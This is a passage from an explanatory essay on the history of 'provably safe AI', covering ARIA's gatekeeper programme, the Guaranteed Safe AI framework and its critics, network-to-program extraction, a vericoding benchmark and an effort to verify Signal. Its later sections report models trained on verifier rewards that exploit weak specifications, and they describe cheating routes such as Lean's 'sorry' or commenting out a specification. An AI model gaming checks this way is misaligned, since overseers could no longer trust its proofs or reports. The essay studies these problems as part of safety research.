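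But he wrote only that a combination of proofs and scientific world models "may be the answer", not that proof was the only path. He also conceded that "formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible", which would rule out a plan that depends on a proof about an AGI itself. He expected instead to use a powerful AI to write specifications for particular tasks and then produce solutions that people could certify. This is close to the version of the proposal Omohundro gave on the podcast, in which the AI stays opaque and the proof covers its output.

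Dalrymple also gave the world model a much larger role. He wanted people to start building mathematical models of the physical and social conditions that human life depends on, because a guarantee about real-world safety requires them. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument also required such models, but anyone who knew it only from its title or the talks could easily have missed this.

Despite the citation, the order of events makes it doubtful that the paper led to ARIA's programme. Dalrymple's bibliography includes his own list of AI safety problems and an account of his "bold plan for alignment", which had been online since April 2023, five months before the paper. Omohundro had also thanked Dalrymple in the paper for discussing these issues with him. Ideas may have passed in either direction, or both men may have reached similar views from the same research.

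The rest of the bibliography doesn't settle whether the 2023 paper influenced Dalrymple. At least five other works in it also appear in the paper's references, including one on the limits of alignment training and one on using language models to translate ordinary mathematics into formal mathematics. Dalrymple might have found them through Tegmark and Omohundro. But anyone writing about proofs and AI in late 2023 would probably have cited several of them, so the overlap shows only that they were reading the same literature. An earlier ARIA plan with a different aim, or a statement from Dalrymple that the paper had changed his mind, would be much better evidence.

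ARIA's programme, Safeguarded AI, began in 2024. Two years later Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as its director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks", meaning systems that check what an AI produces before anyone relies on it.

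Tegmark and Omohundro used "only" in a claim about which methods can control AGI, while ARIA used it in a rule that it hoped governments and companies would adopt. ARIA planned to persuade them with working examples. A government could accept that rule because it considers gatekeepers the safest available option, without believing that every other method must fail.

By May 2026, ARIA had largely given up on this aim. Ammann explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training AI models into tools for formal modelling and verification. That alone is more than ten times the generous estimate of $2 million for Tegmark's foundation and Tallinn in 2023 and 2024. The programme now aims to make verification much faster and cheaper, starting with computer security.

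Ammann also questioned one of the 2023 paper's main attractions, the prospect of getting proofs from an untrustworthy AI. Ammann agreed that nobody should have to trust the AI blindly, but said its usefulness for this work still depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". A checker can reject a bad proof from an uncooperative AI, but it can't make the AI produce a good one or help people write the right specification.

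Ammann's list of further reading has 17 entries. It includes *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but not the paper that called proof the only path.

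## 2024–2025: The objections, and the move from provable to guaranteed

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the paper on Ammann's reading list, appeared in May 2024 with 17 authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple, Stuart Russell, several specialists in formal methods, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted developers of powerful AI to provide a mathematically backed upper limit on the probability that a system will break its safety rules. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system can never break them, but weaker guarantees also count.

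The paper seems to have come from a government meeting rather than a grant. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple thanked the UK AI Safety Institute for hosting the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where they discovered how similar their research plans were, and called this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation".

The acknowledgements don't thank any donor, but some of the authors worked at places that had received money from FLI or Tallinn, including Russell's centre, Tegmark's group at MIT and FAR.AI. Ben Goldhaber, who coordinated the project with Ammann, worked at FAR.AI until early 2025. His profile on FAR.AI's website now lists him with the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI set up with about $25 million. But he moved after the paper came out, and nothing shows that a donor asked for the paper.

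### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee in the 2024 framework needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The *world model* describes mathematically what happens after the AI acts. A rule such as "never injure a patient" is about consequences, so the model has to cover how an action could lead to an injury. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, but it should account for uncertainty. If engineers have good statistics on how often a motor fails, they can give that failure a probability (Bayesian uncertainty). If they know only that a patient's body takes between 3 and 12 hours to clear half of a drug, the guarantee has to hold for every value in that range (Knightian uncertainty).

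Dalrymple and colleagues ranked world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no model, only the assumptions in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and Level 3 is a set of cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully checked. At Level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. Level 5 doesn't need a model, because the safety rule holds in every possible world.

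The *safety specification* defines which consequences are acceptable, and has its own scale from 0 to 7. Near the bottom, people judge the system by intuition, or an opaque AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Handwritten formal rules about a limited property, such as the distance between two cars, are at Level 3. Level 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation, which nobody knows how to write down.

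The *verifier* works out how well the AI meets the specification in the world model:

| Level | What the verifier does | What people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that produces a number | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to large randomised sets | How the system did in the cases tried |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures | Whether the search found any |
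| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would eventually cover every input | A complete answer, but only after unlimited time |
| 8 | Searches in the same way, at a known rate | How much remains unchecked when the search stops |
| 9 | Calculates a limit that the true chance of failure cannot exceed | The limit, which is zero if there is a full proof |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | The limit and the reasons for it |

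Only Levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" illustrates the limits of testing with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car with a true rate of exactly one per million would still have about a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of a perfect record. Engineers who want 95% confidence can claim only that the rate is below about three per million, because *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Even that holds only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars.

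### What a proof about a drug pump covers

For example, a hospital pump might give a patient a painkiller in pulses of 0.1 millilitres, each containing 0.1 milligrams of the drug. The doctor sets a maximum of 2 milligrams an hour, which is 20 pulses. A sensor reports every pulse to the controller, which records the time. When the patient presses a button for more, the controller checks its records. Once it has recorded 20 pulses, it allows another only if the 20th most recent was at least 60 minutes ago.

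Engineers can prove that the controller never records more than 20 pulses in less than 60 minutes:

1. Suppose that it recorded 21 pulses in less than 60 minutes.
2. When the patient asked for the last of them, the 20th most recent pulse was the first of the 21.
3. That pulse was less than 60 minutes old, so the controller would have refused the request.
4. The last pulse therefore never happened, which contradicts the first step.

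The proof holds for any pattern of button presses, so nobody has to predict what the patient will do. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed handling human behaviour the same way, with a model that includes a range of things a person might do and a guarantee that has to hold for all of them.

The wording of the limit matters. If the specification allowed 20 pulses per clock hour, the pump could release 20 just before ten o'clock and another 20 just after, and still pass. Even with the right wording, the proof covers only the code and its records. The patient's safety depends on several other assumptions:

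| Part | What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It reports every pulse | It misses every other pulse, so the patient gets up to 4 milligrams an hour |
| Motor | It releases 0.1 millilitres per pulse, and only on command | A worn valve lets the drug flow freely |
| Drug | Each millilitre contains 1 milligram | A nurse loads a bag that is five times as strong, so the patient gets up to 10 milligrams an hour |
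| Patient | 2 milligrams an hour is a safe dose | The patient's kidneys work slowly, and the drug builds up |

The case in the last row can be dangerous even if the pump works perfectly. Suppose the pump stays within its limit and gives the patient a steady 2 milligrams an hour. If the body clears half of the drug every 3 hours, the amount in the body levels off at about 8.7 milligrams (2 × 3 / ln 2). If clearing half takes 12 hours, it levels off at about 34.6 milligrams.

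The 2024 framework would include these assumptions in the guarantee. Suppose that, for one day of treatment, the sensor and the motor each have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. Staff load the wrong concentration at most once in 10,000 treatments, and at most one patient in 1,000 reacts dangerously to the permitted dose. The chance of an overdose is then at most

0.00001 + 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.00112

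or about 1 in 900, whether or not the failures are independent. Almost 90% of this comes from the patient. More work on the code would achieve nothing, but testing patients' kidneys first might achieve a lot.

Guarantees like this weaken over time. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each period, a proof based on it holds for *n* periods with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.0001 per hour, this lower bound is about 98% over a week but 42% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested approving AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trusted backup system ready.

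### From the only path to a family of approaches

Tegmark had already accepted numerical safety limits in his December 2023 FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*. The 2024 paper included them in its definition of success, so an AI with a sound one-in-a-million limit on its chance of causing harm could count as guaranteed safe, even without proof that harm is impossible.

A guarantee is also possible "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", because the verifier may check only the AI's output. Provable contracts worked this way in 2023, but Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to turn neural networks into readable programs and prove things about those. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described a version of that plan as an alternative to their own framework, because it doesn't need a separate world model. They conceded that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to a quantitative guarantee,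 but expected a world model to be easier in many cases, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

So part of the 2023 paper's "only path" had become a possible alternative in a paper that both Tegmark and Omohundro signed. In the abstract, the 17 authors still called their approach necessary and said that its main rivals fall short. This claim is easier to defend than the 2023 version because the approach now includes so many methods. They also wanted testing and interpretability research to continue as part of a "portfolio", so a donor who accepted their argument would have no reason to put all their money into proofs.

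This still went too far for Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had bet against the unpickable lock. He turned down an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper. In the comments under Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay *Provably Safe AI*, he said he supported the research but found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification" and too dismissive of other approaches. He didn't believe any of the proposed methods would guarantee safety.

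### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) made the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong. He objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules.

One of his main examples was DNA synthesis. The 2024 paper had proposed an AI that checks whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replied that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers had simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker compared the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". FAR.AI, one of FLI's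 largest grantees, thus hosted a critic of the approach as well as Tegmark.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. They wanted the model to include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model would lead to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also pointed out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down. They argued that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible.

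That last argument is weaker than the others, because a defender needs a model that covers every plan, while an attacker has to predict the results of only one. A poisoner can know that cyanide kills without knowing which of a million untested chemicals are harmless.

Omohundro told Dickson that he had a much simpler idea, which was for DNA machines to refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an official body. Another commenter accused Dickson of attacking a proposal that nobody had made, since the 2024 paper also mentions machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". But the paper contains both the simple version and the ambitious one, and in the simple version whoever signs the sequences still has to deal with the biology.

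Even a perfect model of biology would need data about the body in question. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They suggested estimating those facts from observations and being cautious about what remains unknown. Dickson thought the problem deserved much more than a footnote. Google researchers had recently mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

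Omohundro answered that a guarantee doesn't always need such detail. He gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. If the weight has mass *m* and speed *v*, and the spring has stiffness *k*, the total energy *E* always stays the same:

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

Here *x* is the distance from the resting point. The term ½*mv*² can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). If the energy is at most 0.5 joules and *k* is 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point. This limit holds however long the weight bounces, and we don't need to know where it started.

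Another commenter doubted that a complex neural network would have such a convenient shortcut. Omohundro agreed that predicting an intelligent system in detail is likely to be hard, but said people could still limit what it does. That may work for machines that people design. Nobody in the discussion offered a similar shortcut for the human body, so Dickson's objection remains unanswered for viruses and other biological threats.

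### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that harm is hard to specify. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. If the rule instead forbids advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, someone has to find out what it believes. Developers could also have the chatbot reduce something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but it may then learn to talk people out of complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

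They offered several partial answers. Engineers can write rules for a whole system when they can't write them for its parts. For example, a rule that a car must not hit anyone doesn't require a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, although the car still has to recognise pedestrians to obey it. Developers can also choose cautious rules that block some harmless actions. AI could suggest specifications and look for cases where two of them give different results. Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to proofs.

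That last reply is fair but incomplete, because a tester, unlike a verifier, can notice a harm that nobody wrote down, as with the program that returned 8 as the larger of 3 and 5. Hatfield-Dodds challenged his opponents to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent pandemics.

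The lock bet had the same problem. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, someone asked whether a device that opened the lock in a surprising mechanical way would count as picking it. A robot arm taking the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket presumably wouldn't. Another commenter wrote that any specification "will have holes you didn't anticipate" and suggested letting a trusted third party decide whether the chosen definition was good enough. The two sides agreed to use human arbiters, so even for a mechanical lock, which is about as simple as physical security gets, they relied on human judgement as well as a formal definition.

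Programs that interact with other programs are harder still. In the discussion of Dickson's post, a supporter of proof-carrying code imagined a program that uses the internet, and asked how anyone could prove that no series of innocent-looking requests would trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The proof would need a rule against triggering that bug, which is hard to write when nobody has discovered it.

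Omohundro's general answer is to replace vulnerable systems with ones designed to be verifiable. If the database came with its own proof, it wouldn't have the unknown bug. But this protects everyone only after nearly everyone has switched, and he expected the transition to be "very challenging" and thought people might die during it.

### Networks that are too large to verify

Present tools also struggle with large neural networks. One common method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. Omohundro himself gives a simple example of the method's weakness in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0. Basic interval arithmetic treats the two copies of *x* as unrelated, so it allows for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and gives a range from −1 to 1.

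These errors can grow quickly from layer to layer. Suppose that *x* and *y* are both between −1 and 1. One layer of a network calculates *s* = *x* + *y* and *d* = *x* − *y*. The next layer recovers the original numbers:

*x* = (*s* + *d*)/2 and *y* = (*s* − *d*)/2

The true ranges are the same as before, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 for *s* and *d*, and then −2 to 2 for the recovered *x* and *y*. Each such pair of layers doubles the calculated range, so after 50 pairs it runs from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, which is too wide to be useful as a safety limit.

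A critic in the same discussion said that the ranges become enormous even for tiny networks on toy tasks, and would be meaningless for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Omohundro replied that better methods keep track of how quantities are related, but accepted that trying to limit the behaviour of such networks might not be fruitful. As on the podcast, he preferred to leave the network unverified and demand proofs about what it produces. He wrote that an AI that can't supply them "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

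This avoids the technical problem, but a developer who follows the rule has to give up every dangerous task that the AI can't prove safe, even if the AI could do it well. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker supported using AI to build verified tools but thought that offering them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expected the cost of each new system to fall once people could reuse specifications and verification tools. That is plausible for widely used software, where thousands of programs need the same kind of protection, but less so for a new task that needs its own world model.

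### Is this the machine in the proof?

A proof about a machine is useful only if the machine matches its description. Dickson asked how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that its circuits followed the design, with no defects or hidden additions. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the machine it runs on. He concluded that guarantees about physical systems would need continuous, intensive inspections, which leading AI companies would probably resist.

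Attackers have shown that the worry is realistic. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain memory cells repeatedly until data in neighbouring cells changes. Even a valid proof that the program can never write to those neighbours wouldn't prevent this, because the memory chip doesn't behave as the proof assumes. Omohundro used this example to argue for proofs that extend down to the physics of the chip. He and Tegmark wanted to start with simple verified parts, such as sensors and memory that reveal tampering, and combine them into larger verified machines.

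As in 2023, someone would have to trust the first parts and the factory that made them. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that proofs would help rival countries or companies cooperate with very little trust, and compared them to nuclear treaties, which worked partly because each side could check on the other. Those treaties often rely on inspectors who visit the sites, so the comparison also supports Dickson's point about inspections.

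### Estimates, guarantees and adversaries

Dickson accepted that formal methods are valuable for ordinary engineering. NASA engineers used them to check a computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

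One commenter objected that the 2024 framework requires a limit on the probability of failure, not a probability of zero. Dickson replied that the difference hardly matters for the worst threats. A DNA machine that makes a dangerous pathogen in 1% of cases isn't reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic and malicious users are looking for one. He had a point, because the framework's own argument against testing is that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

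Omohundro offered bridges as a counterexample because engineers build them according to precise models and rules, and very few fall down. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theoretical understanding of engineering reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

However, the rules work partly because engineers want their bridges to stand. Another commenter claimed that someone could easily follow modern design principles and still design a bridge to collapse. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and again proposed proving safety against a specified class of adversaries. That would be a real improvement, but an adversary with an ability missing from the specification could still cause a failure.

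The closest real example in the discussion was ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers had analysed with Platzer's tool. Someone pointed out that even this proof assumes that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical problems. Nobody produced a guarantee about a physical system that would hold against a determined and very capable attacker. A newsletter writer who works on guaranteed safe AI agreed with much of Dickson's criticism and thought the 2023 paper had failed to present proof as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

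Omohundro expected AI to do much of the missing work. In *Provably Safe AI*, he and Goldhaber described a hopeful scenario in which someone adapts Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to generate verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". The vulnerabilities did not disappear. Dickson had warned that human experts had spent decades on physical models, biological data and proof systems without getting close to what these guarantees need, so human-level AI might not finish the job quickly either. AI that is better at proving theorems helps most with the verifier, and much less with deciding what counts as harm or measuring the state of a human body.

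### The Singapore Consensus

In 2025 Tegmark helped to write a research agenda in which proof had a much smaller role. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), covers three broad areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Verification is one of three topics in the second area, along with specification and design.

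The definition of verification had also broadened to include "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so a good argument without a number could count. Song and colleagues summed up verification with the question "did I build the system right?", as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had done in FLI's research priorities ten years earlier. The phrase is common in engineering, but both documents also treat verification as one useful kind of research among many. Song and colleagues warned that the current science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks" and described technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

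The planning committee had eight researchers, including Tegmark, Russell, Bengio and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Five people coordinated the writing, two of them from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. The government probably paid for the conference, although the list of contributors doesn't include a funder. Three contributors gave FLI as an employer, while Tegmark was listed under MIT.

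Tegmark was the only person on both the planning committee and the writing team, so he was in a good position to argue for proof. But the organisers set out to record points of broad agreement, and many participants worked on testing, monitoring or interpretability, so they were unlikely to sign a statement that only proof could work. The modest role of verification in the final text therefore doesn't show that Tegmark had changed his mind about it.

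## 2024–2026: From proofs about neural networks to proofs about code written by AI

In early 2024, Tegmark's group at MIT automated much of the 2023 plan for turning a trained network into an ordinary program, but only for very small networks. By late 2025, the group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were putting much of their effort into vericoding instead. Vericoding has progressed much further, but it doesn't examine the network that writes the code.

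### Turning a small network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented a method called MIPS that turns a trained network into Python code. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a *hidden state*, a short list of numbers that serves as memory:

*hᵢ* = *f*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ*) and *yᵢ* = *g*(*hᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the current item, *hᵢ* the memory after reading it and *yᵢ* the output. Training adjusts *f* and *g*, which are small neural networks themselves. MIPS then works as follows:

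1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a test of 65,536 examples.
2. It simplifies the network. Many different sets of numbers produce the same behaviour, so MIPS looks for a tidy set and rounds any number within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It treats the network as a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them.
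4. It looks for short formulas that reproduce those rules, and puts them into a Python program.

For binary addition, the example in Tegmark's 2023 talks, the network receives one digit from each number at every step. Michaud and colleagues recorded about 10,000 hidden states and found that they formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two binary digits, which turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Because the clusters are unlabelled, MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. That program takes the two input digits and the previous carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. The network had learned this ordinary method of addition from examples alone.

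Networks can encode whole numbers in a similar way. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5. The states equal 0.2 + 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5), so the network is probably storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't, and 19 tasks were too hard for both. MIPS failed at adding in base 3, finding the largest number seen so far and checking whether brackets balance. In some networks the clusters were too blurred to give a correct set of rules. Other networks stored quantities on a continuous scale, so they weren't finite-state machines. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate of about 52% applies only to networks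 that worked.

These networks are extremely far from language models. The largest hidden state had 81 numbers, and 16 of the tasks needed only one number. Even the largest network the search allowed would have had a few hundred thousand adjustable numbers, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model has more than a million times as many. Some steps quickly become impractical. Labelling the clusters for three binary digits means trying 40,320 possibilities (8!), and for four digits about 21 trillion (16!). Most of what a language model does has no single right answer, so nobody could require a perfect score before starting.

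The proof was the only part of the 2023 plan that still needed a person. Michaud and colleagues wrote the Dafny proof for the addition program by hand and left automating such proofs to later work. Other researchers have continued the interpretability work. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), which cites MIPS, applies a related idea to attention, a central component of language models. But explaining one component is a much smaller job than replacing a whole model.

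The MIPS paper also shows that some of Tallinn's money went to research on provable safety. Michaud and colleagues described provably safe AI as their ultimate goal and cited the 2023 paper. They thanked Tallinn, Erik Otto, the Rothberg Family Fund for Cognitive Science and the US National Science Foundation, which also supported the work through a physics and AI institute, but they didn't list FLI as a funder. Tallinn's support may have come from the $1 million he gave the group in 2023, but they didn't identify the gift.

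### What a vericoding test asks for

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an AGI might be able to write out its own knowledge as code. Two years later, ordinary language models could program well enough for Tegmark's colleagues to test something similar. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus.

One task is binary addition again. The model receives a definition of a valid list of binary digits, and another that gives the value of such a list as an ordinary number. The specification states that, for any valid lists *u* and *v*, the result must also be valid and

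value(*result*) = value(*u*) + value(*v*)

In vericoding, the model must write both the function and the proof. It gets no examples or English explanation, and nobody looks inside it to see how it adds. MIPS extracted an algorithm from a network trained for one task, whereas vericoding relies on what the model has already learned about programming.

Bursuc and colleagues took tasks from existing verification tests, collections of programming problems and the documentation of mathematical software, and removed any solutions and proofs. If a problem existed only in English or ordinary code, a language model wrote the formal specification. Language models also translated specifications between the three languages, so one problem could become three tasks. About half of the specifications, 6,174, were new or newly translated.

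A model normally had five attempts at each task. After a failure, it received the error messages and could change both the program and the proof. The proof checker alone couldn't prevent cheating, because these languages have commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof. In Lean, for example, a programmer can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Bursuc and colleagues therefore rejected answers that used such commands and stopped models from changing the specification. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, so that the computer would ignore everything in between, but no model tried this.

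Weak specifications were harder to catch. One language model compared each translation with its original, and people inspected a sample. They also examined up to five successful answers for each language and source, at most about 125 in total. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations, so in about a quarter of these answers the model had proved something other than what the task was supposed to require. The proofs were valid, and Bursuc and colleagues kept these tasks because they still test whether a model can meet a given specification, but the difference matters to anyone who wants working software.

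### What the success rates mean

In November 2025 Tegmark presented the results in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for FAR.AI. He gave success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Rust with Verus, and 27% for Lean. He said AI had improved from 68% to 96% in a year at the easier task of supplying a proof for an existing Dafny program.

Most of these numbers combine the successes of nine models, so a task counts as solved if any of the nine solved it. The best individual models did considerably worse:

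| Task | Best single model | Nine models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Write program and proof in Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Write program and proof in Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Write program and proof in Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |
| Supply the proof for a Dafny program | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96% |

Combining models is reasonable for practical use, because a proof checker can pick out an answer that works. It is less suitable for measuring progress, because the 68% from 2024 was the score of a single model, Claude 3 Opus. The fair comparison is therefore an increase from 68% to 89%. The failure rate still fell from 32% to 11%, an impressive improvement for one year.

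Dafny's automated solver does much of the reasoning, while Lean needs a more explicit argument, so a score three times as high doesn't mean Dafny is three times as good for this work. Dafny programs can use integers of any size, whereas Verus must account for machine arithmetic, in which large sums can wrap around. A Verus proof may be harder because it proves more about the real program.

The Lean score also depends on the choice of tasks. The Lean set included 603 tasks that used a new feature of the language, and models solved only 7.6% of them. Excluding these tasks raises the score from 27% to about 33%. Bursuc and colleagues left out another 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, and models solved 41.8% of those. Including them would have raised the score from 27% to about 36%. Deciding which specifications are good enough can therefore change the result as much as a new generation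 of models does.

Most of the tasks had solutions of under 100 lines, and models did worse on longer programs. In a smaller experiment, adding an English description to the formal specification made no significant difference. This suggests that models had trouble finding proofs rather than understanding what the program should do.

Eight of the benchmark's 13 authors worked at the Beneficial AI Foundation and five, including Tegmark, at MIT. They didn't name an outside funder. The foundation presumably paid its own staff, which would make the benchmark one of the clearest cases of Tegmark's non-profit paying for work on proofs.

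### Training an AI to exploit the specification

By 2026, researchers had much larger proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described one in his slides *signal shot pre launch* (2026). A general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte recovers the original. De Moura concluded that "the barrier is no longer AI capability".

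The theorem is useful, but it doesn't show that the compressed file is smaller. A pair of programs that only copied the file would also recover the original every time. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, so there is no reason to suspect that it only copies files, but the proof alone couldn't have ruled that out.

Cheating did become a serious problem in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis that Tegmark supervised. Tan trained models by rewarding them whenever Dafny accepted their answers. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were increasingly exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. The |*a*| + |*b*| program, which passed a weak specification of "the larger of two numbers", would also have earned a full reward.

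Tan removed the weak tasks and trained again, this time letting the model respond to the verifier's feedback. The success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a less dramatic result but one more likely to reflect real skill. Rewarding the models for passing the check had been enough to make them cheat, without hidden aims or instructions to do so. Powerful AI trained to produce proofs would have the same incentive and could be much better at finding gaps.

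In another experiment, Tan left the model unchanged and built a system that broke a Lean proof into smaller goals, read the checker's error messages and tried again. This raised the success rate on a small trial from 46.2% to 69.2%. Those percentages match 6 and 9 successes out of 13, so the trial may have had only 13 tasks. On a larger set, a version of the system solved 7 of 42 tasks it had previously failed. Tan also tried proofs from a real cryptographic library and reported that results "remain weak". Tan thanks no funder in the thesis.

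### The attempt to verify Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation's most ambitious project also started with that library, curve25519-dalek. Tegmark told the FAR.AI audience that his team was verifying Signal, which would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and uses curve25519-dalek for some of the arithmetic.

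The library works with numbers of about 255 binary digits, too long for the 64-digit units that a processor normally handles. It therefore splits each number into five parts:

*a₀* + 2⁵¹*a₁* + 2¹⁰²*a₂* + 2¹⁵³*a₃* + 2²⁰⁴*a₄*

Only the remainder after division by *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19 matters. If the last part grows too large, it spills over by some multiple *c* of 2²⁵⁵. The program can remove that excess and add 19*c* to the first part instead, because

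*c* × 2²⁵⁵ = *c* × *p* + 19*c*

and multiples of *p* don't affect the remainder. This is fast but easy to get wrong. In Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, a set of slides from April, the specification for such a function requires the output to have the same remainder as the input, and each of the five parts to stay within a limit.

The foundation ran two versions of this project. One uses Verus directly on the Rust code, according to the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying*. The other uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the code into Lean, according to Reservoir, Lean's package directory. The foundation's staff could then check whether both versions described the code the same way. The staff record whether each function has an informal specification, a formal one or a finished proof, so outsiders can see what is missing.

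On 20 April 2026 the foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced a much larger effort, Signal Shot, at a workshop in Paris. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, described it as a challenge to the community. Signal Shot was to proceed in stages:

- **Protocols and functions:** prove that the design of Signal's encryption is secure, and separately that individual functions in its code are correct.
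- **Connection:** prove that the code really follows the design.
- **Whole conversations:** cover the management of sessions and the way the different protocols work together.

People would write the specifications, AI agents could write the proofs, and Lean would check them. The foundation's software would also list every unproved assumption, so that none would stay hidden behind a label such as "verified". In April, the slides still included a request for help to "fill out specs and proofs" for much of Signal's code.

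Runtime Verification planned to take part in this work, and its post *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* says the foundation was funding it. The foundation had only about $721,000 at the end of 2024, so it must have found new money or kept the project fairly cheap, but no public source shows who paid.

### What Signal is supposed to guarantee

Signal changes its keys constantly to limit the damage if someone steals one. As Signal explains, this protects messages sent before the theft (*forward secrecy*) and after it (*post-compromise security*).

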